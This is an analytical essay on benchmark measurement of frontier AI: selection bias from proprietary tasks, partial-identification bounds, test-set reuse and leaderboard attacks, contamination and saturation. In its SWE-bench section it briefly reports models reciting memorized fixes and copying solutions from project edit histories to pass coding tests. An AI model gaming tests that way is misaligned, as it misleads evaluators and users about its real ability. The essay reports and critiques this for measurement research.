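# Measuring frontier AI capability when the hardest real tasks are proprietary

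## Why the hardest tasks stay inside firms

Frontier AI capability is what the most advanced AI models can do at a given time. Researchers, governments and investors track it mainly through benchmarks. A benchmark has a set of tasks, a grader that decides whether each answer is acceptable (an answer key, a program or a person), and a score, usually the share of tasks the model got right. MMLU, one of the best known, has multiple-choice questions on subjects from genetics to international law. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020, compared with 25% for random guessing, and that GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, there is almost no room for higher scores. MMLU is now saturated, meaning it no longer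 separates the best models from one another.

Benchmarks can also fail through contamination, which happens when test items or their answers reach a model during training and inflate its score. The usual defense is a hidden test set, which the evaluator (whoever runs the test and reports the result) withholds from the public and sometimes also from the model's developer.

Individual scores feed into broader measures. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, introduced the measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve that relates this time to the model's chance of success. On Lee's figures, GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released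 by Anthropic in February 2026, had one of about 12 hours. A capability index is a single number for a model's general ability, fitted to its scores on many benchmarks. The research organization Epoch AI builds one from 41 benchmarks and gives models more credit for doing well on the harder ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind that index, uses the resulting series to make simple forecasts and spot sudden accelerations.

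All of these measures use tasks that somebody was able to obtain. But a claim such as "this model can do a week of professional work" covers a task population, meaning all tasks of that kind, whether or not anyone can test models on them. Much of that population consists of proprietary tasks, which are real work whose content the owner keeps from the public. If those tasks differ systematically from the ones in benchmarks, the scores have a selection bias.

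### A merger model as an example

Suppose a bank is advising a company on whether to buy a smaller rival. An analyst builds a merger model, a spreadsheet that forecasts the combined company's finances, partly to show the buyer's board how the deal would affect earnings per share. Say the buyer earns $500 million a year on 250 million shares, or $2.00 a share. The rival earns $80 million, and the buyer would pay by issuing 50 million new shares. To keep earnings at $2.00 a share for existing shareholders, the merged company would have to save $20 million a year after tax, which would bring its earnings to $600 million on 300 million shares. Saving $30 million would raise earnings to about $2.03 a share, and saving only $10 million would lower them to about $1.97.

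An AI model can do that arithmetic, and anyone can write a public test of it. Estimating the savings is harder because it requires knowing the rival's supplier contracts, which plants overlap, and how much of the savings promised in its last acquisition the buyer achieved. That information is in confidential files and colleagues' memories. The standards are also largely unwritten, such as how optimistic a financial model's assumptions can be for a particular board before a senior banker sends it back. The work takes weeks, and the analyst has to rebuild parts of the spreadsheet as the offer price changes.

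No program can check whether the analyst did the job well. A script can confirm that the balance sheet balances, but not that $30 million was a sensible estimate. Even the merged company's later earnings wouldn't be enough to judge the work, since they also depend on the economy and on how well the managers handled the merger.

Lee describes the same features in workplaces generally, where tasks are connected to other tasks, goals change along the way, and people may disagree afterward about whether the work was good. Grading is especially hard in finance. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") that a computer can test whether code runs, but no objective test exists for a good financial analysis. AI companies have responded by paying professionals billions of dollars in total to write detailed standards for good work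 in their fields. Mercor, one of the firms that recruit these professionals, says that about 30,000 of them work on its platform each week.

Written standards make grading possible, but they don't supply the bank's files. Some companies build imitations instead. micro1 sells AI developers a mock holding company where AI agents can practice financial services and calendar management. In a remark from Forbes reproduced in beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*, micro1's head, Ali Ansari, says developers now see the "noise" of real environments as necessary for accurate tests. Ansari has a product to sell, but the demand for real workplace records suggests that developers agree.

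Long tasks are also expensive to time. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to establish how long its tasks take people, so timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, by Lee's calculation. Lee also doubts that experienced programmers would sign up, since many would have to leave their jobs to find the time. After METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's November update, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. For the longest ones, METR relies on estimates of how long a person would need, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

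### What sharing would cost the owner

The task owner is the firm or person that holds a real task, its files and its accepted solution. The bank has several reasons not to give the merger model to an outside evaluator. US law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so the bank would lose that protection if it published its valuation methods. Much of the file came from the client and the rival under confidentiality agreements, so the bank isn't free to share it. Until the companies announce the deal, a leak could also move share prices and break securities law. A few years later the information no longer moves markets, but the agreements may still bind the bank, and it still wants the client's future business.

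Preparation takes expensive labor as well. Someone who knows the deal has to remove names and figures while keeping what made the task difficult. That person must also reconstruct the request as it stood on the first day and write a standard that an outsider could use to grade the result. The bank's competitors benefit as much as the bank does from better public knowledge of what AI can do, so each firm does best if some other firm contributes.

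Developers have tried to get real tasks from workers instead of firms. In January 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI and the data company Handshake AI wanted contractors to upload real work from their current and past jobs. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, contractors were to supply the actual files, pair each with the manager's original request, and favor complex work that had taken a long time. OpenAI offered a tool to help them remove confidential material. Villpress (2026) relays a warning from Evan Brown, an intellectual property lawyer, that a developer that leaves redaction to contractors could face trade-secret claims, and that contractors might breach agreements with former employers even after redacting the files.

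A task that a developer sees can also end up as training data. Working from leaked documents, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that those prompts can include sensitive personal information. Companies often negotiate stricter terms. For example, Reddit's advertising terms include a commitment from its AI providers not to train on advertisers' materials, according to the marketing trade site PPC Land. Such clauses help, but a customer cannot easily verify that a provider keeps to them, and a breach would spoil the task as a test of that provider's later models.

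Firms have also begun to regard private tests as a competitive asset. In July 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, published an essay urging companies to "create your private evals" (evaluations), arguing that these define what good work means inside the organization. He also complained more broadly that companies using AI give up not only money but also the know-how in their prompts and corrections. Latent Space (2026), a podcast interview with Nadella, touched on another reason for private tests, which is that developers can push up their scores on any public one.

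Nolan (2026), in *Big Tech’s top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*, points out that Nadella's company, Microsoft, sells the kind of protected environment his essay recommends, and that Palantir, whose chief executive Alex Karp makes a similar argument, also profits from the worry about losing knowledge. PPC Land adds that Nadella doesn't measure how much value leaks through prompts and corrections. The essay is therefore better evidence of how large firms are being encouraged to think about their tests than of how much knowledge they lose.

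### Arrow's information paradox

An evaluator who offers to pay for tasks is trying to buy secrets, and markets in secrets work badly. Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) explains that a buyer can't tell what a piece of information is worth without seeing it, and a buyer who has seen it no longer needs to pay. Complete property rights would solve the problem, since the seller could then reveal the secret and still charge for its use. But Arrow thought the law could protect information only partly, because any productive use of it gives some of it away, and employees carry it with them when they change firms.

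An evaluator buying the merger model as a test, for example, would want to know before paying whether the task is difficult, whether the files are complete and whether the accepted solution is right. The evaluator would have to read the material to find out, and could then write a similar task about two invented companies without owing the bank anything.

Arrow suggested that buyers who can't inspect information before buying it may rely on the average past value of similar information, and so buy the wrong things. In a market for test tasks, this would probably skew the supply toward less valuable tasks, because an average price attracts owners of ordinary tasks while owners of unusually valuable ones will turn it down.

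Task owners also face a problem that Arrow's inventors did not. A test task that leaks into training data loses its value as a test for everyone, including its owner, whereas an inventor can still use a manufacturing method that has leaked.

Some start-ups that are closing down, however, have sold their internal messages and emails for AI training, sometimes for six-figure sums, according to a Forbes report that Gizmodo summarizes. SimpleClosure, a company that helps start-ups wind down, planned a marketplace for such archives, including code. This roughly fits Arrow's reasoning, because these sellers no longer have a business to protect. Their archives are real workplace material, but they're a poor sample of the work at a successful bank or chip maker.

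Nadella called the July essay "The Reverse Information Paradox" because, with AI, the buyer has to give away knowledge to use what they bought. Private tests have the same problem, because whenever the bank tries its merger task on a model that runs on the developer's computers, it sends the task to the developer.

### Who holds the secrets

How much this matters depends on who owns the task and who controls the model. An ordinary firm can test a publicly available model on its own tasks. It can rely on contract terms to protect its files, or download an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters the developer has published) and keep everything on its own machines. The firm then knows how well the model does on its work, but the public doesn't, because the firm has little reason to announce the result and outsiders couldn't check it if it did.

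AI developers are task owners too. Their own research is some of the most important work to measure, because forecasts of AI speeding up its own development depend on it. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) notes that the most consequential AI research takes place inside frontier companies that outsiders can see into only partly. A realistic imitation of that research would also need a lot of expensive computing power. A developer can test its model on its own research tasks without revealing anything to another company, but outsiders have to rely on the results it chooses to publish. Even results from a familiar kind of measure can be hard to interpret. Anthropic has adapted Epoch AI's capability index for internal use, drawing on hundreds of benchmarks that are mostly its own, and an online notes page titled *Epoch AI* warns that the resulting scores aren't directly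 comparable with the public ones.

Testing is most awkward when both the firm's tasks and the developer's model are secret, as when the model hasn't been released. A bank won't send its deal files to the developer, and the developer won't give the bank its model's weights, the numbers produced by training, because they could be copied. Neither can run the test alone, so both must trust any person or machine that acts as a go-between.

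### Hard to obtain or hard to do

A task can be difficult to access without being difficult to do. Firms guard routine files as closely as difficult ones. An outsider may fail at the bank's task mainly because they lack the contracts in the folder, and the job might be ordinary for an AI model that had them. Some of the hardest tasks are also public. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes a collection of mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve, chosen so that a program can check any proposed solution.

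Figures from inside AI companies suggest that in-house work is harder for models, at least in research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from capability-index scores with data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact multiples don't deserve much weight, because they compare an extrapolation with the companies' own accounts of their work. But a mismatch of definitions would have to be serious to produce a gap that wide by itself.

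The hardest tasks may stay inside firms because the work is messy, not because it is secret. METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgment but didn't require access to any firm's files. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

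Hard tasks probably tend to be private because people do most long, loosely specified work inside organizations, which have the reasons described above for keeping it private. Secrecy itself probably doesn't make a task difficult. The link between difficulty and secrecy is weak in pure mathematics, where the great unsolved problems are public. It may well be strong in banking and chip design, but nobody outside those firms has a representative set of their tasks to test this on.

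## What missing tasks and repeated testing do to a score

If firms share easy work more readily than hard work, a benchmark built from shared tasks will overstate how well a model does on the firms' work as a whole. Survey statisticians have long faced the same problem when people don't answer questionnaires, and their formula for the resulting error also works for tasks.

Each task in the population has a chance s that its owner shares it and a chance p that the model completes it. If E[ ] stands for an average over the whole task population, then E[p] is the model's true average. A task's weight in the benchmark is proportional to s, so with a reasonably large number of tasks:

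Score on shared tasks = E[sp] / E[s]

Score − true average = (E[sp] − E[s]E[p]) / E[s] = Cov(s, p) / E[s]

The covariance, Cov(s, p), is positive when the model tends to do better on the tasks that owners are more likely to share, and negative when it tends to do worse on them. Bethlehem, in *Working with Response Probabilities* (2020), uses an equivalent formula for surveys. The error disappears if sharing is unrelated to success, or if every task has the same chance of being shared, however small. Otherwise, a low response rate allows much larger errors. Bethlehem calculates that a survey with a 60% response rate can miss the true mean by at most 0.8 standard deviations. For a Dutch web survey that 170,000 of 12.8 million adults chose to fill in, the limit is 8.6.

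Collecting more tasks helps less than one might expect. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) uses an exact formula for the error in a sample's average. The error is the correlation between being in the sample and the answer given, times √((N − n)/n), times the standard deviation of the answers in the population, where n is the sample size and N the population size. Suppose a benchmark has 276 tasks from a population of a million, and the model can do half of the million. A correlation of only 0.005 between a task being in the benchmark and the model succeeding at it would make the score 15 points too high.

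### A firm with 100 tasks

Suppose a firm's work consists of 100 tasks. It shares routine tasks fairly often but almost never shares hard ones. It tests the best model available today, then tests the best one available a year later.

| Type of task | Number | Chance of sharing | Success now | Success a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 50 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Intermediate | 30 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
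| Hard | 20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| All 100 tasks | 100 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Shared tasks only | 27 | – | 0.81 | 0.93 |

On average the firm shares 20 routine tasks, 6 intermediate ones and 1 hard one, so hard tasks are a fifth of its work but one twenty-seventh of the benchmark. Dividing the covariance between sharing and success (0.037) by the average sharing rate (0.27) gives an error of about 0.14, the gap between 0.81 and 0.67.

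The benchmark overstates the level in both years but understates the gain. The true average rises by 17 points and the shared-task score by only 12, because the model was already good at the routine tasks that dominate the benchmark and improved most on the tasks the firm keeps private. In general, the error in the gain is the covariance between s and the change in p, again divided by E[s].

Whether progress looks too slow also depends on how it is measured. The failure rate falls from 19% to 7% on shared tasks and from 33% to 16% on all tasks. An analyst who sees only the shared tasks will therefore underestimate progress when counting percentage points (12 instead of 17) but overestimate it when calculating the relative drop in failures (more than 60% instead of about half).

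### When the errors change sign

The shared-task score can also overstate the gain in percentage points with the same sharing rates. Suppose that a year before the table begins, the best model succeeded on 30% of routine tasks, 10% of intermediate ones and none of the hard ones. Over that year, the true average rose by 49 points, from 0.18 to 0.67, while the shared-task score rose by 56. The shared-task score rose more because performance improved most on routine tasks, which are the ones the firm shares. Such a benchmark can therefore exaggerate progress while models are learning easy tasks and then understate it once they move on to hard ones.

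Benchmarks that select tasks because models fail them have the opposite problem, in that their scores are too low. Suppose an evaluator had all 100 tasks, ran the current model once on each, and kept only the failures. About 5 routine tasks, 12 intermediate ones and 16 hard ones would remain, and the current model would score zero on them by construction. If success on each attempt is partly luck, with the probabilities in the table, the same model would score 45% on a second attempt without having improved. Next year's model would score 70%, well below its true average of 84%, but the apparent gain of 70 points is four times the real one.

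Missing tasks can also change which of two models looks better. Suppose a rival model succeeds on 85% of routine tasks, 70% of intermediate ones and 40% of hard ones. It scores 0.80 on the shared tasks, just behind the first model's 0.81, but its true average is 0.715, well ahead of the first model's 0.67. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) describes the same danger in tests of coding agents, where one model can win on the code repositories an evaluator has tried but lose once the rest are included.

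### Bounds that assume nothing

Calculating the size of the error with the formula requires already knowing how the model does on the missing tasks. Flygare and Hedlin make the same point about surveys in *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*, where nonresponse makes the covariance hard to estimate. In 1989 the economist Charles Manski instead worked out what the available data imply without any assumption about the missing cases.

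Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, retells Manski's example of a researcher who interviews a random sample of homeless people and wants to know what share will have a home six months later, but by then can find only some of them. The lowest possible share comes from assuming that everyone missing is still homeless, and the highest from assuming that they all have homes.

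The firm shared 27% of its tasks, and the model's success rate on them was 0.807, which contributes 0.27 × 0.807 = 0.22 to the overall average. The true average is 0.22 if the model would fail every missing task and 0.22 + 0.73 = 0.95 if it would complete them all. The shared-task results are consistent with any value in between. Having 100 times as many tasks wouldn't narrow this range if the firm still shared only 27% of them. As Molinari emphasizes, this kind of uncertainty shrinks only with better data, such as data with fewer missing cases.

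The bounds are even less helpful for measuring progress. A year later they run from 0.25 to 0.98, so on this evidence alone the newer model might be much worse. If the analyst assumes that the newer model is at least as good on every task, the gain is between 3 and 76 points.

Narrower bounds require assumptions. The usual one is that the missing tasks resemble the shared ones, which gives a single estimate of 0.81. That assumption is wrong in this example, and Molinari points out that the data can never refute an assumption of this kind. Error bars calculated from the tested tasks don't protect against the mistake. In a controlled test in *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, 2026), prediction intervals contained the right value about 95% of the time for the kind of response the benchmark measured, but only 10% for a kind it didn't measure.

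A weaker assumption is that the missing tasks are no easier on average than the shared ones, which lowers the upper limit and leaves a range of 0.22 to 0.81. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) used the same reasoning. Illinois had tested only about 0.5% of its people, so the worst-case range for the infection rate covered almost everything from 0 to 100%. Doctors mostly tested people with symptoms or known contacts, so it was reasonable to assume that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested ones. Together with assumptions about test accuracy, this lowered the upper limit to 52%. But for a benchmark of tasks that models have failed, the sensible assumption is that the missing tasks are no harder on average than the shared ones, so the score becomes a lower limit on the true average.

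An analyst may also assume a minimum success rate on the missing tasks. If the model's rate on those tasks is at least half its rate on the shared ones, the true average is between 0.51 and 0.81. Evidence for this assumption has to come from outside the benchmark, for example from the firm's own staff.

The firm could help most by publishing how many tasks of each type it has, without revealing any of them. An evaluator could then weight the results for each type by its share of the firm's work and recover the true average of 0.67, provided that the shared tasks are typical of their type. One shared hard task is too few, however, because the estimate comes out at about 0.83 if the model completes it and 0.63 if it doesn't. A few more hard tasks would help the evaluator much more than another 20 routine ones.

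### The best of 27 scores

A hidden test set can mislead when developers use it repeatedly, even if its items are a perfect random sample and nobody outside ever reads them. Suppose a developer tests 27 variants of a model, each of which would complete half of the task population, on 276 hidden items and announces only the highest score. (Meta reportedly tested 27 variants on a public leaderboard before releasing Llama 4.)

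The standard error of one score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 276) = 0.03, or 3 points. The highest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution averages about two standard deviations above the mean, so the announced score would be about 6 points too high. This would happen even if the developer hadn't trained on the test or said anything false about it.

Six points is probably too much, though, because variants of one model succeed and fail on many of the same items, so their scores aren't independent. By picking the highest score, the developer benefits only from luck that differs between variants, not from a hidden set that happens to suit them all. If r is the correlation between any two variants' results on the same item, the extra 6 points become 6√(1 − r).

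*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) provides a rough value for r. The paper compared 66 models on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6, which would reduce the inflation from 6 points to just under 4. Variants of a single language model may well be more alike than those 66 models, and a correlation of 0.9 would reduce the inflation to about 2 points.

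Language models also make similar errors, but the published figures often measure whether models give the same wrong answer, while the inflation depends on whether they fail the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that agreement on wrong answers is higher between accurate models and between models with shared characteristics. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, but at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The 87% figure therefore can't simply replace r in the calculation.

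### Learning from the scores

A developer who uses each score to decide what to submit next can inflate results much faster than one who only picks the best score from a fixed list. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack on a test with yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits many sets of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and then submits the most common answer among them for each question. Each kept set agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages.

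The inflation from this attack grows roughly with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of items, while the inflation from choosing the best of k fixed entries grows only with √(log k / n). With 276 submissions on 276 items, the attacker would score about 71% without knowing any answers, compared with about 58% or 59% for the luckiest of 276 independent guessers.

An honest analyst can make a similar mistake. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated data in which 10,000 variables had no relation to the label. The analyst chose variables that seemed to predict the label in both the training data and a held-back set of 10,000 examples, then tested the finished model on the same held-back set. The model scored more than 63% there, although no model's true accuracy could exceed 50%.

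Private test sets inside companies can get this much use. Yining She and Lei Lin analyze 574 past runs of one in-house benchmark for a data-analysis agent in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026). A full run has about 520 questions. If those runs had been independent entries of equal ability, the best would have scored 6 to 7 points too high by chance. The runs were of successive versions of one agent, so the real figure could be quite different. Even so, a company that reports its best result from such a history should also report the number of runs.

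### Two ways to reveal less

Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, a procedure called Thresholdout that stands between the analyst and the held-back data. It works as follows:

1. For each query, it compares the model's score on the training data with its score on the held-back data.
2. If the two are within a set threshold, with some random noise added, it returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the scores roughly agree.
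3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-back score with noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise keeps any single item from having much influence on the answers. With high probability, every answer is close to the true value until the budget runs out. With n held-back items, the number of queries can grow exponentially in n, as long as the number that overfit grows more slowly than n².

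Dwork and colleagues note that any other initial estimate can replace the training score. This would suit a test of a commercial model, because the developer could submit the score it intends to advertise and the evaluator would confirm it or return a noisy correction. However, with the constants in the proof, the mathematical guarantee requires more than a million test items to keep 27 answers within 10 points of the truth with 95% confidence, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues used much less noise in their own experiment than the proof requires, and the method still prevented overfitting.

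Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, is for leaderboards, where people mainly want to know the best result so far. It publishes a new, rounded score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Scores can't exceed 100%, so only a limited number of submissions can raise the best score by that margin. The leaderboard's full history therefore reveals little about the hidden answers, however many submissions a participant makes.

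With high probability, the best score the Ladder publishes differs from the true best by at most a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test items. No method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than √(log k / n). The Ladder's bound is good for large tests, but for 27 submissions on 276 items it is about 0.3 before multiplying by the constant, which is too loose to be of much use.

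Blum and Hardt also tried the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a competition website. The rankings hardly changed. This shows that the Ladder needn't disrupt a normal contest, but it's a weak test of whether the Ladder prevents overfitting, since the contest had little to prevent.

The protection also weakens when one participant controls several accounts, because the number of items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of those accounts, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015). A developer that enters 27 variants under separate names has 27 accounts. Publishing more detail also weakens the protection. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) examines leaderboards that report several criteria, such as separate scores for coding and mathematics. With a fixed number of criteria, the required test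 size grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the number of criteria also grows logarithmically, the required size grows with the square root of the number of submissions. An attack that used only leaderboard feedback opened a gap of almost 12 points on the Open LLM benchmark, but it had a budget of 32,768 submissions.

Ordinary reuse has done less damage than these attacks. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers built new test sets to check old results. Absolute scores fell, but models that had improved on the old tests mostly improved on the new ones too. One explanation is that the models are similar to each other. Blum and Hardt suggest another, that people who only check whether they have clearly beaten the previous best are in effect already using the Ladder. Neither explanation is much reassurance when a developer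 tries many variants on a small hidden set and publishes one score.

### Public design with private content

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues from Stanford and other universities recommend keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching answers to the key, and the method of combining results into one score. The design is the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that its scores reflect that ability.

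One argument for keeping test content private is that models can memorize published problems. In one check, GPT-4 solved ten of ten older programming problems from the website Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. Another argument draws on economic models of incentives. In one model, a worker who doesn't know how much each part of the job counts toward the reward spreads effort across all of them. A developer might similarly stop concentrating on whatever a benchmark rewards most. The argument for making a test's design public is that outsiders otherwise can't tell whether, for example, a test of "general intelligence" mostly tests coding.

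Truong and colleagues' main precedent is the SAT, the US college admissions test. The College Board keeps active questions secret but publishes specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. The researchers acknowledge that AI testing differs in an important way, because a student forgets most of the questions, while a company that runs a model for an evaluator could record every one. They therefore want evaluators to replace hidden items regularly.

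The argument for hiding content to prevent memorization is strong, but the rest of the evidence is mixed. The paper has no experiment comparing its proposal with the alternatives, and the economic models make different assumptions. In one model described in its appendix, secrecy makes a classifier less accurate because the designer doesn't know what people believe about the rule. In another, groups that pool what they learn about a hidden rule gain an advantage over groups that can't. A large developer with many private test runs could have the same advantage over a small one.

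The line between content and design is also unclear for scoring. Truong and colleagues place the aggregation method in the private part, yet they say the public design should explain how the evaluator derives scores. Publishing the method seems better, because readers need it to interpret the result and the guarantees for Thresholdout and the Ladder don't depend on keeping the procedure secret.

Keeping test content private doesn't reduce selection bias. If the 27 shared tasks in the example become a hidden test set, the model still scores 0.81 when its true average is 0.67. A benchmark is also harder to validate than the SAT, because colleges eventually see their students' grades, but the results that would show whether a benchmark predicts success at merger modeling are in banks' confidential files.

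Publishing a test's design could reduce both errors in this section if the evaluator disclosed more than the paper proposes. An evaluator could publish how many tasks of each type the population contains, how many of each are in the test, and how many variants each developer entered before choosing one. The counts by type would let readers reweight the scores, and the number of entries would let them estimate how much of the best score is due to luck. None of this would reveal a test item, though the evaluator would need task owners to supply the population counts.

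## Hidden test sets compared with public ones

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified is a well-documented case of models memorizing public test items. Each of its 500 problems comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a bug or missing feature, along with the code from before the project's programmers addressed it, and writes its own fix. The fix must pass tests that the model isn't shown. But the descriptions, tests and original fixes are all on the public internet, where AI developers collect training data.

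### What models had already seen

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers screen out bad problems from an older benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) justifies the decision with an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. Usually the tests required a detail of the original fix, such as the name of a function, or checked for features that weren't in the problem description.

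82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are flawed. If no model could pass any of them fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named "edit_only" that the description didn't explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns per problem. For some tasks, each of them reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem text. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced parts of the fix, including the line numbers.

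Memorization can offset the points a model loses to flawed tests. It probably helps most on the flawed problems, because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply the unstated detail the tests require. The audit shows that models had been trained on some of the answers, but it doesn't estimate how much this raised their scores.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement after finding fewer and milder signs of contamination in its public portion (it also has a commercial set built from companies' private code). But the test had other flaws. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken, and The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company withdrew its endorsement. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the test because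 some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories.

### How much exposure raises a score

Measuring the effect of contamination requires two models that differ only in whether they saw the test. Nobody outside OpenAI could train a second GPT-5.2 without the SWE-bench problems, but researchers can make this comparison with small models. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on text containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the test questions and solutions from MATH, a set of competition problems.

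Models trained on 10 or fewer copies of the test scored little better than models that had never seen it. Scores jumped at around 100 copies, and some heavily contaminated models got nearly everything right. Scores fell back to almost zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, so the models had memorized solutions without learning any mathematics.

A model that has seen a test in training can still get a normal score on it. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted the text of the reference solutions. They fitted a curve to estimate the best result an uncontaminated model could reach with unlimited computing power. Almost every model that had seen even one copy of the test beat that estimate, although its test score had barely changed.

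Recitation also weakened when the models were trained on more fresh text or their output was made more random. Randomness hurt long solutions most. For the largest model with 316 copies, a standard amount of randomness reduced accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens (word fragments) and by about 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. This suggests that weeks of professional work would be harder to recite than an exam answer.

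But frontier models may benefit in ways this experiment couldn't detect. The small models had almost no mathematical ability, so they could earn a point only by reciting a complete solution from memory. GPT-5.2, which could already program, needed to remember only the name of one parameter.

### Do hidden tests last longer?

Hidden tests might also remain useful for longer, since developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for this effect in 60 text benchmarks, of which 56 were public and 4 private. They measured saturation by how closely the five best models on each leaderboard were bunched together. If s₁ is the best score, s₅ the fifth best and n the number of questions, then:

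SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Saturation index = exp(−R²)

SE estimates the noise in the difference between the two scores, so R compares the spread among the top models with what chance might produce. An index near 1 means the benchmark can no longer separate them. On Math-500, a set of 500 problems, the top score was 99.2% and the fifth was 98.2%. SE was 0.034, R was 0.30 and the index was 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 expert-written questions, the gap was 11.4 points and the index was 0.22.

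Akhtar and colleagues counted 29 of the 60 benchmarks as saturated, meaning their index was at least 0.7. Public and private benchmarks had similar index values, with no statistically meaningful difference. The two groups were also similar in age, so age doesn't explain the result. The researchers conclude that benchmark creators shouldn't rely on private test sets alone to prevent saturation.

The conclusion is reasonable advice, but four private benchmarks are too few to show that secrecy has no effect. In the best possible outcome for secrecy, none of the four would be saturated, and all 29 saturated benchmarks would be among the 56 public ones. Even then, Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.11, above the usual 0.05 threshold. A count of saturated benchmarks therefore couldn't have shown a significant advantage for private tests. Akhtar and colleagues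 compared the index values themselves, which is more sensitive, but with four values only a very large difference would be detectable.

The index also depends heavily on dividing by √n, where the usual formula for a standard error divides by n. The researchers did this so that a few very large benchmarks wouldn't dominate the results, but it means Math-500 counts as having about 22 questions. With the usual formula, Math-500's index falls from 0.92 to 0.14, which moves it from the most saturated of their five categories to the second least. They report that this change hardly affects the ranking of benchmarks (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of benchmarks stay in the same category.

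The saturation index measures how well a test separates the leading models, not whether their scores are accurate. For example, the top five models might score between 93% and 95% on a public test of 500 questions, mostly from memory, and between 60% and 62% on a hidden version. The index would be 0.92 for the public test and 0.98 for the hidden one, so the hidden test would count as more saturated even though only its scores reflect ability. Secrecy can keep scores valid without helping to separate the leading models, and Akhtar and colleagues' data cover only separation.

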